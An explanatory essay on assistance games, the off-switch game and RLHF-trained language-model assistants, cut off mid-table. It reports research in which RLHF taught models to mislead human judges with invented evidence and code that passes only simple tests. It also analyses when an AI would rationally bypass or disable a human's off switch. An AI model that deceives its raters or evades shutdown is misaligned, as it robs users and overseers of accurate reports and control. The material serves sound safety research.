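# Should language-model assistants be designed to stay uncertain about what their users want?

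## What an assistance game is, and three ways to make it a design target

Language-model assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude take requests in ordinary language, which leaves things out. Suppose a user gives an assistant access to her inbox and types "delete my old promotional emails". She may want to delete everything more than a few months old that her mail program has filed under Promotions. Or she may only want to delete advertisements for sales that have ended, and would be annoyed to lose the flight voucher and two receipts filed in the same folder. Her request fits both readings, so the assistant can act on the more likely one, ask her which she meant, or do something in between, such as moving the messages to a bin from which she can recover them.

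An assistance game is a mathematical model of this predicament in which two players choose actions and receive payoffs. Both players want exactly the same thing, but only one of them, the user, knows what it is. Some researchers, most prominently the computer scientist Stuart Russell, have proposed the assistance game as a template for AI in general. They would build machines that start out unsure what people want and learn it from what people say and do. In a simpler rival design, a language-model assistant carries out instructions within limits its developer has set, guesses sensibly where the instructions are vague, and asks few questions. Choosing between the two designs is hard, partly because "build it as an assistance game" can mean several different things.

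### The players, the prior and the shared reward

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard definition of an assistance game. It describes a human and a robot, but the parts of the definition also apply to an email assistant with little change.

At every moment the world is in some state *s*, consisting of the messages in each folder and what the user and assistant have said so far. The user has a set of actions aᴴ (typing a request, answering a question, dragging a message out of the bin) and the assistant has its own set aᴿ (deleting, archiving, asking). A transition rule gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions. Only the user observes the intent, θ. A reward function R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) gives both players the same number, which depends on θ. For example, deleting the voucher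 doesn't reduce the reward under one intent but reduces it a good deal under the other. Both players also know the prior, a probability distribution over starting states and intents.

Play begins with a draw of θ from the prior, which only the user gets to see. The players act, collect the reward, move to a new state and go on. A pair of strategies is optimal if it maximises the expected total

E[ R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … ]

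where Rₜ is the shared reward at step *t* and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) adapts this definition to chat. The conversation is part of the state, and the intents are sentences in plain English. The reward is how well the outcome serves the intent, minus the burden on the user of reading questions, writing answers or putting up with a wrong action. Because of this subtraction, an assistant that shares the reward has reason to find out what the user wants without pestering her.

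### Learning from what the user says

When the user speaks or acts, the assistant turns its prior into a posterior by Bayes' rule:

posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) × P(what the user said or did | θ)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The assistant does the multiplication for each candidate intent, then rescales the results to add up to one. The factor on the right is the user model, the assistant's assumption about how a person with a given intent would talk and behave.

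In an invented example of the rule, 70% of users who might make this sort of request want the whole folder cleared, and 30% want only the lapsed offers deleted. A clear-everything user would write "delete my old promotional emails" with probability 0.2, and a lapsed-offers user would write it with probability 0.1, because lapsed-offers users more often write "expired". The products are 0.14 and 0.03, so the posterior for clearing everything rises to about 82%. The user then adds "the sales are all over anyway". If a clear-everything user would say this with probability 0.05 and a lapsed-offers user with probability 0.3, the products become 0.007 and 0.009, and the lapsed-offers reading is now more likely, at about 56%.

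With a different user model, the assistant would have reached a different belief from the same conversation. If it had assumed that both kinds of user were equally likely to choose the opening phrase, it would have ended at 72% for lapsed offers. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) treats it as a distinctive feature of assistance games that the belief update depends on the human's whole strategy, including what else they might have said, as well as on the action the assistant sees.

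This makes the full game hard to solve, because each player's best strategy depends on the other's. A user who expects broad deletions will add "but keep the receipts", and an assistant that expects such additions will treat their absence as evidence about what the user wants. Researchers usually avoid this circularity by fixing a user model, which specifies how likely each user action is in each state under each intent. The user then becomes part of the assistant's environment, and the game becomes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem in which the assistant is the only decision-maker and the user's intent is hidden. To solve it, the assistant considers each available action, how the user might respond, how the posterior would change, and what it would then be best to do. The solution is optimal "with respect to the user model", as Nguyen-Hien and colleagues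 put it, so it is not guaranteed to be optimal if real users behave differently.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved the stronger result that the two-sided game can be turned into a single planning problem without first fixing the user's strategy. They imagine a coordinator who gives both players their strategies before the user learns θ. An optimal assistant can therefore forget the history and keep only the current state and its posterior over θ. They also warn that the solution is the best the pair could do if they had coordinated perfectly beforehand, which real users and assistants have not.

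If no further evidence about the user's objective could ever arrive, the assistant would be right to average over the possible rewards and maximise the expected value like any fixed objective. Russell accepts this in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, but adds that the replacement fails as soon as more evidence may come. In the inbox, an assistant that has replaced its uncertainty with an average has no reason to ask a question or keep deleted messages recoverable, because it has already settled what counts as a good outcome.

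### From hidden folders to human preferences

The idea predates the term "assistance game". In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (2007), Fern, Natarajan and colleagues described an assistant that watches someone work towards a goal it cannot see, with the goal as the hidden part of a POMDP. In the longer journal version, Fern and colleagues (2014) called this a hidden-goal Markov decision process. In one of their test cases, a computer user clicks through directories towards the folder where she wants to open or save a file, and the program guesses the destination and offers a short cut. Her habits and the directory layout are given as part of the problem, and the habits need not be optimal "in any sense". Even with the habits given, Fern and colleagues showed that finding the best assistant strategy is, in the worst case, about as hard as the hardest problems in planning under partial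 observation, which is one reason nearly everyone since has used approximations.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled the user as a player in a game instead of taking her behavior as given. They started from inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer what someone wants from what she does, assuming she does it well. This approach has two flaws. The first is that a robot that learns its owner wants coffee could start seeking coffee for itself instead of bringing it to her, which is easy to fix. The second, more fundamental flaw is that someone who makes coffee efficiently, as though nobody were watching, teaches an observer very little.

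In their toy example, a human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ, with θ somewhere between 0 and 1. If θ = 0.51 and she ignores the robot, she makes two paperclips, for a reward of 1.02 instead of the 1.00 she would get from one of each. A robot that assumes she is acting as an expert would learns only that θ is above one half. Starting from a uniform prior, its best choice is to make 90 paperclips, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she had made one of each, the robot would have concluded that she hardly cares which she gets and made 50 of each, worth 50. She would lose 0.02 on her own items but gain 4.1 from the robot's. Because they share a reward, she has reason to teach and the robot has reason to learn without either being told to.

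Russell built a general programme on this in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) and summarises it in three principles: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. He uses "assistance games" as the later name for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Dylan Hadfield-Menell makes a slight distinction between the two, saying on the podcast AXRP (2021) that the 2016 model is a subclass of assistance games, meant as the simplest base case, and that a realistic version would have many people, changing rewards and much more hidden information. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, presents what they describe as the first provably efficient learning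 algorithms for a human and an assistant who play such a game repeatedly.

### What a request means, and what a user values

θ covers much more when it stands for the preferences of humanity than it did in the folder example. The definition permits both uses, since θ can be anything that fixes the reward, but the same symbol then represents two rather different kinds of uncertainty.

One is uncertainty about what a request means. For example, does "old promotional emails" include receipts? There are usually a few possible readings, and the user can settle it with one short answer because she knows which she meant. The ambiguous questions that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used for testing have this form. Each comes with a list of conditions, one of which the user meant.

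The other is uncertainty about what the user values, such as how much she minds losing a record that she might want in three years, or whether she prefers a tidy inbox to a complete one. The household-planning tasks in the same study come closer to this, because the assistant has to satisfy preferences that the request leaves unstated. These preferences also affect later requests, and the user may never have put them into words. The basic game assumes that she knows θ, which is reasonable for what she meant by a sentence she has just typed but less so for her deeper preferences. Russell mentions extensions of the model to people who do not know their own preferences, so the assumption is not essential to the theory.

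There is no sharp line between the two. *Open-Universe Assistance Games* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shopper whose assistant starts with the goal "buy cake ingredients". After some conversation, the goal becomes buying ingredients for a vanilla cake for twelve. The assistant also learns of a separate goal, to buy no dairy, but only after asking what else it should consider. The number of guests clarifies the original request. The dairy goal is harder to classify, because it might reflect an allergy, a conviction or a guest's diet. The paper replaces the fixed θ with a set of user goals that changes during the conversation.

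The distinction between meanings and values matters because a good instruction-follower also has to work out what an instruction means. The rival designs differ mainly in whether the assistant should keep a running estimate of what the user cares about beyond her instructions, and how much weight it should give that estimate.

### Training on ratings

Commercial assistants are usually trained with a recipe that ends in reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, rather than as players in an assistance game. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) called this recipe the dominant one. A developer first trains a network to predict large amounts of text, then tunes it on examples of good answers. People rate or compare the tuned model's answers, and the developer uses their judgements to fit a reward model, which predicts how highly a person would rate an answer. Further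 training pushes the assistant towards answers that the reward model scores well. The person judges answers from outside the exchange, whereas in an assistance game she is a player with her own aim. Training therefore raises predicted approval, which may not track the reward under her actual θ. The recipe doesn't require the assistant to assign probabilities to possible intents, though a network could form something like them during training.

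### Mechanism, training objective, standard of conduct

One way to apply assistance games to design is to build in an explicit mechanism for tracking uncertainty. The system keeps a list of possible intents with a probability for each, revises the list after every message and consults it before acting. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built such a system around an existing language model, without further training. The model proposes a handful of intents in plain English and scores how well each fits the conversation, and the surrounding program uses those scores to choose between asking and acting. Ma and colleagues had a language model repeatedly judge which of two sets of goals was likelier, then used the wins and losses to calculate an estimate for each set. Developers can read such a list, which is an advantage. But the method is only roughly Bayesian, because it uses a language model's verbal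 judgements in place of a prior and a user model, which Nguyen-Hien and colleagues admit may not exist in trustworthy form.

A developer could instead use the game as a training objective. They would train the model in many simulated assistance games, reward it according to the simulated user's hidden θ, and let training find whatever internal workings earn high reward. Laidlaw and colleagues did this in a version of the building game Minecraft. Their program drew a house from a dataset and showed it only to a simulated builder. Each correct block earned a point and each wrong one lost a point, whether the builder or the assistant placed it. Their assistant has explicit components: network outputs that predict rewards and the builder's next actions, and a search procedure that uses these predictions to plan. But when they switched the search off at test time, the builder still needed about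 158 actions, the same as with the search on, compared with 200 when working alone. The trained network could evidently help under uncertainty without explicit planning at the moment of use. It is unclear whether this carries over to language models, for which Laidlaw and colleagues offer only a proposed method.

The loosest reading treats the game as a standard of conduct and doesn't prescribe how the assistant is built or trained. Evaluators work out what an ideally uncertain assistant, with a sensible prior and a realistic user model, would do with the request about the emails, then judge the real assistant by how close it comes. A system that met the standard by obeying a written rule, such as "confirm before deleting anything that cannot be restored", would pass. Hadfield-Menell's view in the 2021 interview is closest to this reading. He called assistance games "first and foremost" an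 analytical tool, useful for finding out what a safe interaction would look like, and said that merely building current systems as solutions to such games would not meaningfully reduce the risk of catastrophe. His reason was that methods for tracking uncertainty were not good enough, which may be out of date because he was speaking before ChatGPT existed. Another weakness of the standard is that two reasonable evaluators could choose different priors and user models, and so define the ideal differently.

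An argument for one of these readings may not support another. If ratings reward flattery, that is a reason to change the training objective, but it has little bearing on whether the finished system should keep a list of hypotheses. In the off-switch game, a machine lets a person stop it because it is unsure what she wants. The argument applies only if the machine's choices depend on that uncertainty, so it doesn't cover a system that has merely learned to look hesitant. If nobody can tell what a trained network computes inside, that is a problem for the mechanism but not for the standard of conduct, which anyone can check from outside. And a good case for explicit probabilities over the meanings of a sentence may be a poor one for explicit probabilities over a person's values, because the candidates are harder to list and a single answer seldom decides between them.

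## The case for uncertainty: better help than training on approval

Proponents of assistance games claim that keeping assistants uncertain about what users want would make them more helpful, whether or not it also makes them safer. They argue that an assistant trained to win approval will guess too soon, ask too few questions and sometimes make its work look better than it is. An assistant that shares the user's goal but is unsure what that goal is has less reason to do these things. Laidlaw and colleagues make this argument in *AssistanceZero*, but their Minecraft experiment supports only part of it. Most of the evidence that approval is a bad target comes from other work.

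### What a rating leaves out

When developers collect comparisons for RLHF, raters usually compare conversations that differ only in the assistant's last message. For the request to delete old promotional emails, one reply might report that the assistant has deleted 214 of them, and another might ask whether to keep receipts and vouchers. The question helps only once the assistant acts on the answer, but the rater judges the replies before then, when one job looks finished and the other doesn't. A rater who thinks of vouchers may still prefer the question, but the procedure doesn't show raters what the user lost because of the hasty reply.

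Laidlaw and colleagues conclude that training a model to give single replies that people rate highly discourages clarifying questions and hedged answers. They infer this from how the training is set up and don't measure how raters treat questions, so careful raters may already reward good ones. Their objection is also more to rating single replies than to training on approval, so a developer could address much of it by having people rate whole conversations.

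### Fooling the rater

People also approve of things that are wrong, and rating whole conversations would not help with that. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how much worse training makes this problem. They took two small open models, one that answered questions about long passages and one that wrote programs, and trained both with a standard RLHF procedure. They paid 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. The judges did not know whether an output came from before or after the training.

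After training, approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. On programming tasks that the model got wrong both before and after training, judges accepted 30% of its programs before and 48% after. On the reading questions, acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41% to 65%, or from 47% to 70% when the reward model came from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares replies from different models. The trained question-answering model was better at inventing evidence and at sticking to one line of argument. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that passed the few simple tests people tried. One such program passed all four of a judge's tests but only 27% of the full set. Judges spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and still made more mistakes, so a lack of effort doesn't explain their errors.

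In the programming half of the study, Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements of code to fit a reward model, so they rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests in the set, as a stand-in for human judgement. They chose this measure because their judges relied on simple tests, and it agreed with a judge nearly as well as two judges agreed with each other.

They also ran the comparison that matters most for assistance games, training the same models on whether the output was right. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. Judges' acceptance of wrong outputs rose far less than it had under training on approval, so rewarding correctness removed most of the incentive to persuade. On the reading questions, though, the explanations were now generally unconvincing and left judges unsure, because the reward depended only on the chosen answer and did not teach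 the model to explain it.

The experiment used models of about seven billion parameters and hurried judges, so the effects may differ in size for current assistants with more careful raters. It still gives good reason to distrust approval as a training target, but no direct reason to make an assistant uncertain about what its user wants. Everyone involved knew that the user wanted the right answer or a working program, and the remedy was to check for it. Where a test can determine whether the output is correct, a developer can do that without treating the user's goal as hidden from the assistant. Proponents of assistance games therefore need the further premise that good help often depends on what the particular user wants, which no test suite contains.

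### What a shared hidden goal rewards

In an assistance game, the reward depends on θ, whatever the user believes. If the assistant deletes the flight voucher and reports that all went well, it loses the same amount of reward whether or not she notices. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore argue that the game removes the incentive to deceive that ratings create, although some incentives to influence the user remain even when the reward is shared. Because the reward covers the whole exchange, the assistant also benefits from learning θ.

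Uncertainty can also help the assistant before it learns what the user wants. Suppose a user pastes in some rough notes and asks for "something I can send the client". The assistant assigns a probability of 0.4 to her wanting slides, 0.35 to a letter and 0.25 to a one-page table. A document in the right format is worth 10 to her, and one in the wrong format is worth nothing. Checking the figures in her notes is worth 3 whatever the format. The assistant has time for two steps, and she will mention the format unprompted after the first.

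If the assistant waits for her to speak and then drafts the document, it earns 10. If it starts on slides at once, it has a 0.4 chance of being right, in which case it can use the second step to check the figures, for a total of 13. Otherwise it has to start again on the right document and ends with 10, so starting on slides earns 11.2 on average. If it checks the figures first and then drafts whatever she asks for, it earns 13 for certain. The best plan is therefore to spend the first step, while the assistant is still uncertain, on work that suits all three formats, and to choose the format after she has spoken.

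Scoring the steps separately gives a different result. As a first step, drafting slides has an expected value of 4 and checking the figures only 3, so a developer who rewarded single responses would train the assistant to draft slides, even if every score were honest. The case for assistance games therefore combines two objections, one about who does the scoring and one about how far ahead the scoring extends, and each can be remedied without the other.

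The calculation treats learning and helping as parts of one plan. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah, Freire and colleagues, 2020) showed that when the user model is fixed, the assistant can solve a single POMDP, so it doesn't need a separate phase for learning the goal.

### A building game with a hidden blueprint

Three formats are easy to list, and earlier experiments with assistance games had fewer than twenty possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues wanted a game with too many goals to list. Their version of Minecraft uses an 11 by 10 by 10 grid, and each position holds one of ten block types, counting air. On each turn a player can move, place a block, break one or do nothing. This gives over 20,000 actions, though most are unavailable at any given moment. The builder and the assistant have to build a house that only the builder can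 see, and there are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The assistant can help with some tasks, such as digging out the foundation, while knowing little about the house, but others, such as the final decoration, require it to know much more.

The players cannot message each other. The assistant learns only from watching the builder place and break blocks, so the game cannot test whether the assistant asks clarifying questions, the behaviour that the argument against ratings began with.

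Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at this game. The assistant was trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular method that tries out actions and makes the ones that lead to higher reward more likely. It easily learned to build a house it could see. When the house was hidden, it didn't help, and a simulated builder needed 203 actions with the assistant and 200 without.

The cause is probably a noisy reward. The players share it, so a good score may reflect the builder's work rather than the assistant's. A sensible guess also loses a point when it turns out to be wrong. Early in training, the assistant knows nothing about houses and mostly places blocks where they don't belong, so it learns to leave them alone and builds little or nothing. Hiding the goal from an assistant is therefore not enough to make it helpful, and with a weak training method it can make the assistant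 passive.

Rewarding the assistant only for blocks it placed itself, with an extra signal for choosing the right type of block, raised the share of the house it built to 7%. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this change abandons the assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant may gain by stopping the builder from placing blocks and placing them itself.

### Predicting the house and the builder

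PPO had to learn both what the house looked like and how to help build it from the same noisy signal. AssistanceZero separates these tasks. It extends AlphaZero, the program that reached superhuman play in chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. That search depends on the result and value of each move. The assistant knows neither, because the builder's next move and the value of a block both depend on the hidden house.

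The network in AssistanceZero fills these gaps with predictions. It reads the history of the game and produces four outputs. One proposes actions for the assistant, and another estimates the total reward still to come. A third gives, for every position in the grid, a probability for each type of block that the finished house might have there. The last predicts the builder's next action. During the search, the program samples the builder's moves from this prediction and scores each imagined turn by averaging over possible houses:

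estimated reward = Σ p(θ | h) × R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)

The sum runs over the possible houses θ, and *h* is the history including the imagined moves. If the network gives a position a 70% chance of being stone and a 30% chance of being empty, placing stone there has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. At 40% and 60%, the expected reward is −0.2, so the assistant does better to leave the position alone for now. Because the network predicts the house again after each imagined move, the search can also find that the builder's next few blocks will probably show whether the position should be stone or empty.

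This is explicit uncertainty in the sense defined earlier, but the task makes it easy to represent. Because the reward adds up block by block, the network can keep a separate set of probabilities for each position instead of comparing whole houses. Few requests in ordinary language can be divided into parts that are scored separately.

The program trains the network on games that the assistant plays with a simulated builder. After each batch, it adjusts the network's proposed actions towards those the search favoured, its estimates of total reward towards the rewards that followed, and its predictions of the house and the builder's moves towards the real ones. Training therefore requires access to the true goal at every step, both to calculate rewards and to check the predictions. The finished assistant does not need this access, but a developer of chat assistants would have to find a substitute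 for it before training could start.

The assistant built 27% of the house when paired with a simulated builder that imitated people. The pair completed about 80% of the house, compared with 71% for the builder alone. When the team removed the assistant's memory, the part of the network that carries information from one turn to the next, its contribution fell to roughly zero, as one would expect if its usefulness came from gathering evidence about the house.

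### Finding a realistic builder

An assistant that practises with an unrealistic partner may be useless to a real one, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated builders with real people. Two that learned purely by maximising reward built much faster than people, finishing about 96% of the house in five minutes compared with 42%. Builders that imitated recordings of five people made human-like moves, but their small errors accumulated and they finished less than 20% in the same time. The team chose a hybrid that searches for rewarding moves while staying close to the imitated ones, which finished 44%.

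In this game, assistants that had practised with the two reward-maximisers were the least helpful across the whole set of builders. Theorists often model people this way, as acting more or less optimally for their goals, because it makes the Bayesian calculation simple.

### Against imitation, in simulation and with people

To compare assistance games with current practice, the team built Minecraft counterparts of the early stages of language-model training. They first recorded 10,000 episodes of a simulated builder and trained a network to predict the builder's next move without seeing the blueprints. This assistant acts only when it is confident about what the builder will do next, much as a code-completion tool does. They then tuned the network to imitate an experienced player who had helped people build, also without seeing the blueprint.

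The test used the hybrid builder, which is more thorough than the one in the earlier trials and needed 245 actions when it worked alone. The predicting assistant reduced this to 240 and the imitating one to 241. The AssistanceZero assistant reduced it to 179 and built about 26% of the house, compared with 2% to 3% for the other two.

AssistanceZero had some advantages in this comparison. It was tested with the same simulated builder it had trained with. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues avoided this in their work on clarifying questions by giving their assistant a different user model from the one that simulated users in the tests. Laidlaw and colleagues also paired their assistants with other simulated builders, and most pairings still saved the builder work. AssistanceZero's rivals also had much less to learn from. The imitating assistant had only nine recorded sessions of expert help, whereas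 AssistanceZero had about eight million steps of simulated play, going by its training settings. Part of the gap may therefore reflect the shortage of recordings, although the team tried 540 combinations of settings to make the best use of them.

A more important limitation is that the experiment left out RLHF. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that the usual RLHF method does not allow for a second player in the environment. It would also require people to judge single actions out of context, and it is hard to say whether a step left was more helpful than a step up. They add that for language models, the imitation stage alone often performs nearly as well as the full RLHF process. That may be a fair reason to accept imitation as a baseline, but neither of the methods tested against training on a hidden goal had learned from anyone's approval. The experiment therefore shows that training on a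 hidden goal can beat prediction and imitation, but not that it beats training on approval.

The human study addresses the worry about simulated builders. Sixteen people each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitating assistant, with the AssistanceZero assistant and with an experienced human player, in varying order. They did not know which assistant they had. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, their average ratings were 1.7 for the imitating assistant, 3.1 for AssistanceZero and 4.0 for the human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. The ratings are rough because the study had only sixteen participants and one human expert, but the gap between the two trained assistants is much wider than the margin of error.

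Participants most liked how the assistant responded to correction. In one recorded game, it built the walls too high. The player broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant worked out the intended height and removed the rest. It also dug out a foundation after watching a player mark the outline, and finished a roof from its first few rows while the player worked elsewhere. The assistant learned these ways of inferring the goal and preparing for several goals by training on the shared reward, without anyone programming them in.

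However, the participants were unusual in that each had a complete, fixed blueprint, which the game could show as translucent blocks. Someone who wants help with a difficult letter has no such blueprint, and may find out what she wants to say by reading a draft.

### From blocks to conversation

A chat version of the game needs user goals that are hidden from the assistant, and researchers have begun to generate them. *AssistanceZero* ends by briefly proposing something similar. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), a language model reads real conversations from WildChat, a large collection of exchanges with chatbots, and summarises what each user wanted. A simulated user then receives the summary and talks to the assistant for up to five turns, while the assistant sees only the conversation. A judge that is also given the goal scores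 the outcome. This reproduces the structure of the Minecraft game fairly closely. But a goal extracted from a transcript can contain only what the user managed to convey there, so it is a better guide to what a request meant than to what the user values.

Another way to create the gap is to start from a full specification and withhold parts of it. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) does this, varying how much is missing and how much interaction the assistant may use, and then evaluates the trained assistants with real users. It measures both the quality of the output and how much the exchange burdens the user. The Minecraft study could not weigh these against each other because its assistant could not ask questions.

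An assistant may also be useful without inferring a goal at all. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) proposes training a coding assistant to write only the text that is predictable from what the programmer has already written. The assistant takes the longest continuation whose likelihood under a language model stays above a threshold. It fills in the routine code and leaves the design decisions to the programmer. This is meant to bring people quickly to a point where they have many choices, which would help them whatever they turn out to want. If that works, an assistant could do much of the preparatory work in the client example without tracking how probable each format is.

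The predicting assistant in Minecraft similarly acted only where it was confident about the next move, and it built 2% of the house. The comparison is loose, because programs contain long stretches of routine code, while houses are less repetitive at the level of single moves. Still, it suggests that inferring the goal is worth the effort when the goal is easier to predict than the next move. For example, the first few rows of blocks may show the shape of the roof even when the player's next block is hard to predict.

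## The off-switch argument: why an uncertain assistant would let itself be stopped

An assistant that is unsure what its user wants has a reason to watch her, ask her and prepare for more than one answer. It may also have a reason to let her stop it. This claim is more about safety than helpfulness, and is the best-known result about assistance games.

In a 1951 radio talk quoted in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), Alan Turing imagined people keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". A machine with a fixed goal has an incentive to prevent this, even if nobody gave it an instinct for survival, because almost any goal is harder to reach once the machine is off. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues tried adjusting a machine's reward to remove this incentive.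 According to *The Off-Switch Game*, this at best made the machine indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted a machine with a positive incentive to leave the switch working.

### Act, switch off or ask

Suppose the email assistant is considering whether to delete everything in the Promotions folder for good. Let U be the value of this to the user. U depends on her intent θ, so she knows it and the assistant doesn't. The assistant moves first and has three options:

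- It can delete the messages in a way that gives her no chance to intervene, for a shared payoff of U.
- It can switch itself off, for a payoff of 0.
- It can tell her what it plans to do and wait. She then either lets it go ahead, for a payoff of U, or switches it off, for a payoff of 0.

Let π(U) be the probability that she lets the assistant go ahead when the deletion is worth U. The assistant's incentive to defer is the expected value of waiting for her decision, minus the value of the better of its other two options:

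Δ = E[π(U)U] − max{E[U], 0}

The assistant calculates both expectations from its own beliefs about U. Suppose it believes there is a 0.8 probability that the user wants the folder cleared, which makes the deletion worth +10, and a 0.2 probability that she still needs some of the messages, which makes it worth −20. Deleting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. If the assistant defers and the user is rational, she allows the deletion when it is worth +10 and stops it when it is worth −20, so deferring is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 on average. The incentive to defer is the difference, 8 − 4 = 4.

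With a rational user, Δ is never negative, whatever numbers the assistant starts from. When U is positive, she lets the assistant go ahead, so deferring has the same value as acting and a higher value than switching off. When U is negative, she stops it, so deferring has the same value as switching off and a higher value than acting. Deferring is therefore at least as good as either alternative in every case, and so on average. Its advantage over acting is the average loss she prevents, which is 4 in the example, and its advantage over switching off is the average gain she permits, which is 8. Δ is the smaller of the two. If the assistant gives some probability to both a positive and a negative U, both advantages are above zero, and so is Δ.

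Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the theorem that free information never has negative expected value. The assistant learns from the user's decision whether U is positive or negative, and it shares her interest in the answer.

This is why it matters that her decision depends on U. If a faulty switch turned the assistant off 20% of the time regardless of U, leaving the switch in place would be worth only 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, and the assistant would do better to disable it. The assistant's uncertainty also matters. If it knew the deletion was worth 10, deferring to a perfectly rational user would only tie with acting, and any chance that she would make a mistake would make acting better.

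Very little uncertainty is enough to break the tie in favour of deferring. If the assistant thinks the deletion has a 99% chance of being worth +10 and a 1% chance of being worth −20, the expected value of acting is 9.7 and that of deferring is 9.9. But the incentive to defer has shrunk from 4 to 0.2, so a much smaller drawback to deferring would cancel it.

### A human who makes mistakes

People sometimes stop things they should allow and allow things they should stop. Suppose the user makes the wrong choice with probability ε in either case. In the original example, she allows a good deletion with probability 1 − ε and a bad one with probability ε, so deferring is worth

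0.8 × (1 − ε) × 10 − 0.2 × ε × 20 = 8 − 12ε

Acting is still worth 4, so the incentive to defer disappears at ε = 1/3. At higher error rates, the assistant should bypass her, even though she may still be right more often than not. The assistant that is 99% sure loses the incentive at a much lower error rate. For it, deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1ε and acting is worth 9.7, so an error rate of about 2% is enough.

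Sometimes a machine is right not to let its user switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler can't judge how well it is driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch. But an overconfident machine could reason about a competent adult in the same way.

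To study this trade-off, they assumed that people mostly make mistakes when little is at stake:

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

The parameter β measures how noisy the person's choices are. When β is close to zero she is perfectly rational, and when it is very large she chooses almost at random. In the email example, a user with β = 10 would stop 27% of good deletions and allow 12% of bad ones, and deferring to her would be worth about 5.4. The incentive to defer lasts until β reaches about 19, when she would stop 37% of good deletions and allow 26% of bad ones.

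If the assistant's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive takes a simpler form. For a normal variable, E[π(U)U] equals μE[π(U)] + σ²E[π′(U)], where π′ is the rate at which her probability of allowing the action rises with its value. Subtracting the value of acting or switching off leaves

Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ|P(C)

Here C is the event that she overrules the assistant's best guess, by stopping an action it expected to be good or allowing one it expected to be bad. The first term is what the assistant gains because her interventions depend on U, and it grows with the assistant's uncertainty. The second is the expected loss from her interventions if they were unrelated to U. If her choices don't depend on U at all, the first term is zero, and the assistant has no positive incentive to defer, however uncertain it is.

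Real beliefs need not be normal, and real mistakes need not follow this curve. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, removed both assumptions. They showed that the assistant's best choice depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value when good, its average value when bad, and the probability that the human decides correctly in each case. When the assistant would otherwise act, it should defer if

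P(bad) × P(she stops it, if bad) × average loss > P(good) × P(she stops it, if good) × average gain

In words, the harm she would prevent has to outweigh the benefit she would block. (The published theorem has a misprint in one term, but its proof gives this version.)

The two kinds of mistake have very different effects under this rule. In the email example, a user who never stops a good deletion is worth asking as long as she catches some bad ones. But a user who stops more than half of the good deletions is not worth asking, even if she catches every bad one. This is awkward for safety, because a careful overseer who halts the machine whenever she is in doubt will also stop many good actions, and each time she does, the machine has less reason to let her decide.

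A designer might respond by making the assistant less sure of itself than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this by simulating a designer who builds a robot for customers she has never met. The robot receives a noisy signal of what its customer wants, and the designer can program it to treat the signal as noisier than it is. This strengthened the robot's incentive to defer to the customer, but past a point it made the robot less valuable, because the robot still has to choose which action to propose. The loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. The robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence.

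### A human who knows less than the machine

Even a perfectly rational person can make the wrong decision if she lacks information. The original game rules this out by assuming that the human knows everything relevant that the machine knows. That assumption is unrealistic for a coding agent that has just read a thousand files. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) examined the game without it in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*.

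In their main example, a user wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has obtained some code for the job, written for either the older or the newer version, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

| User's system | Older code | Newer code |
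|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (crashes the computer) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (fails harmlessly) | +5 |

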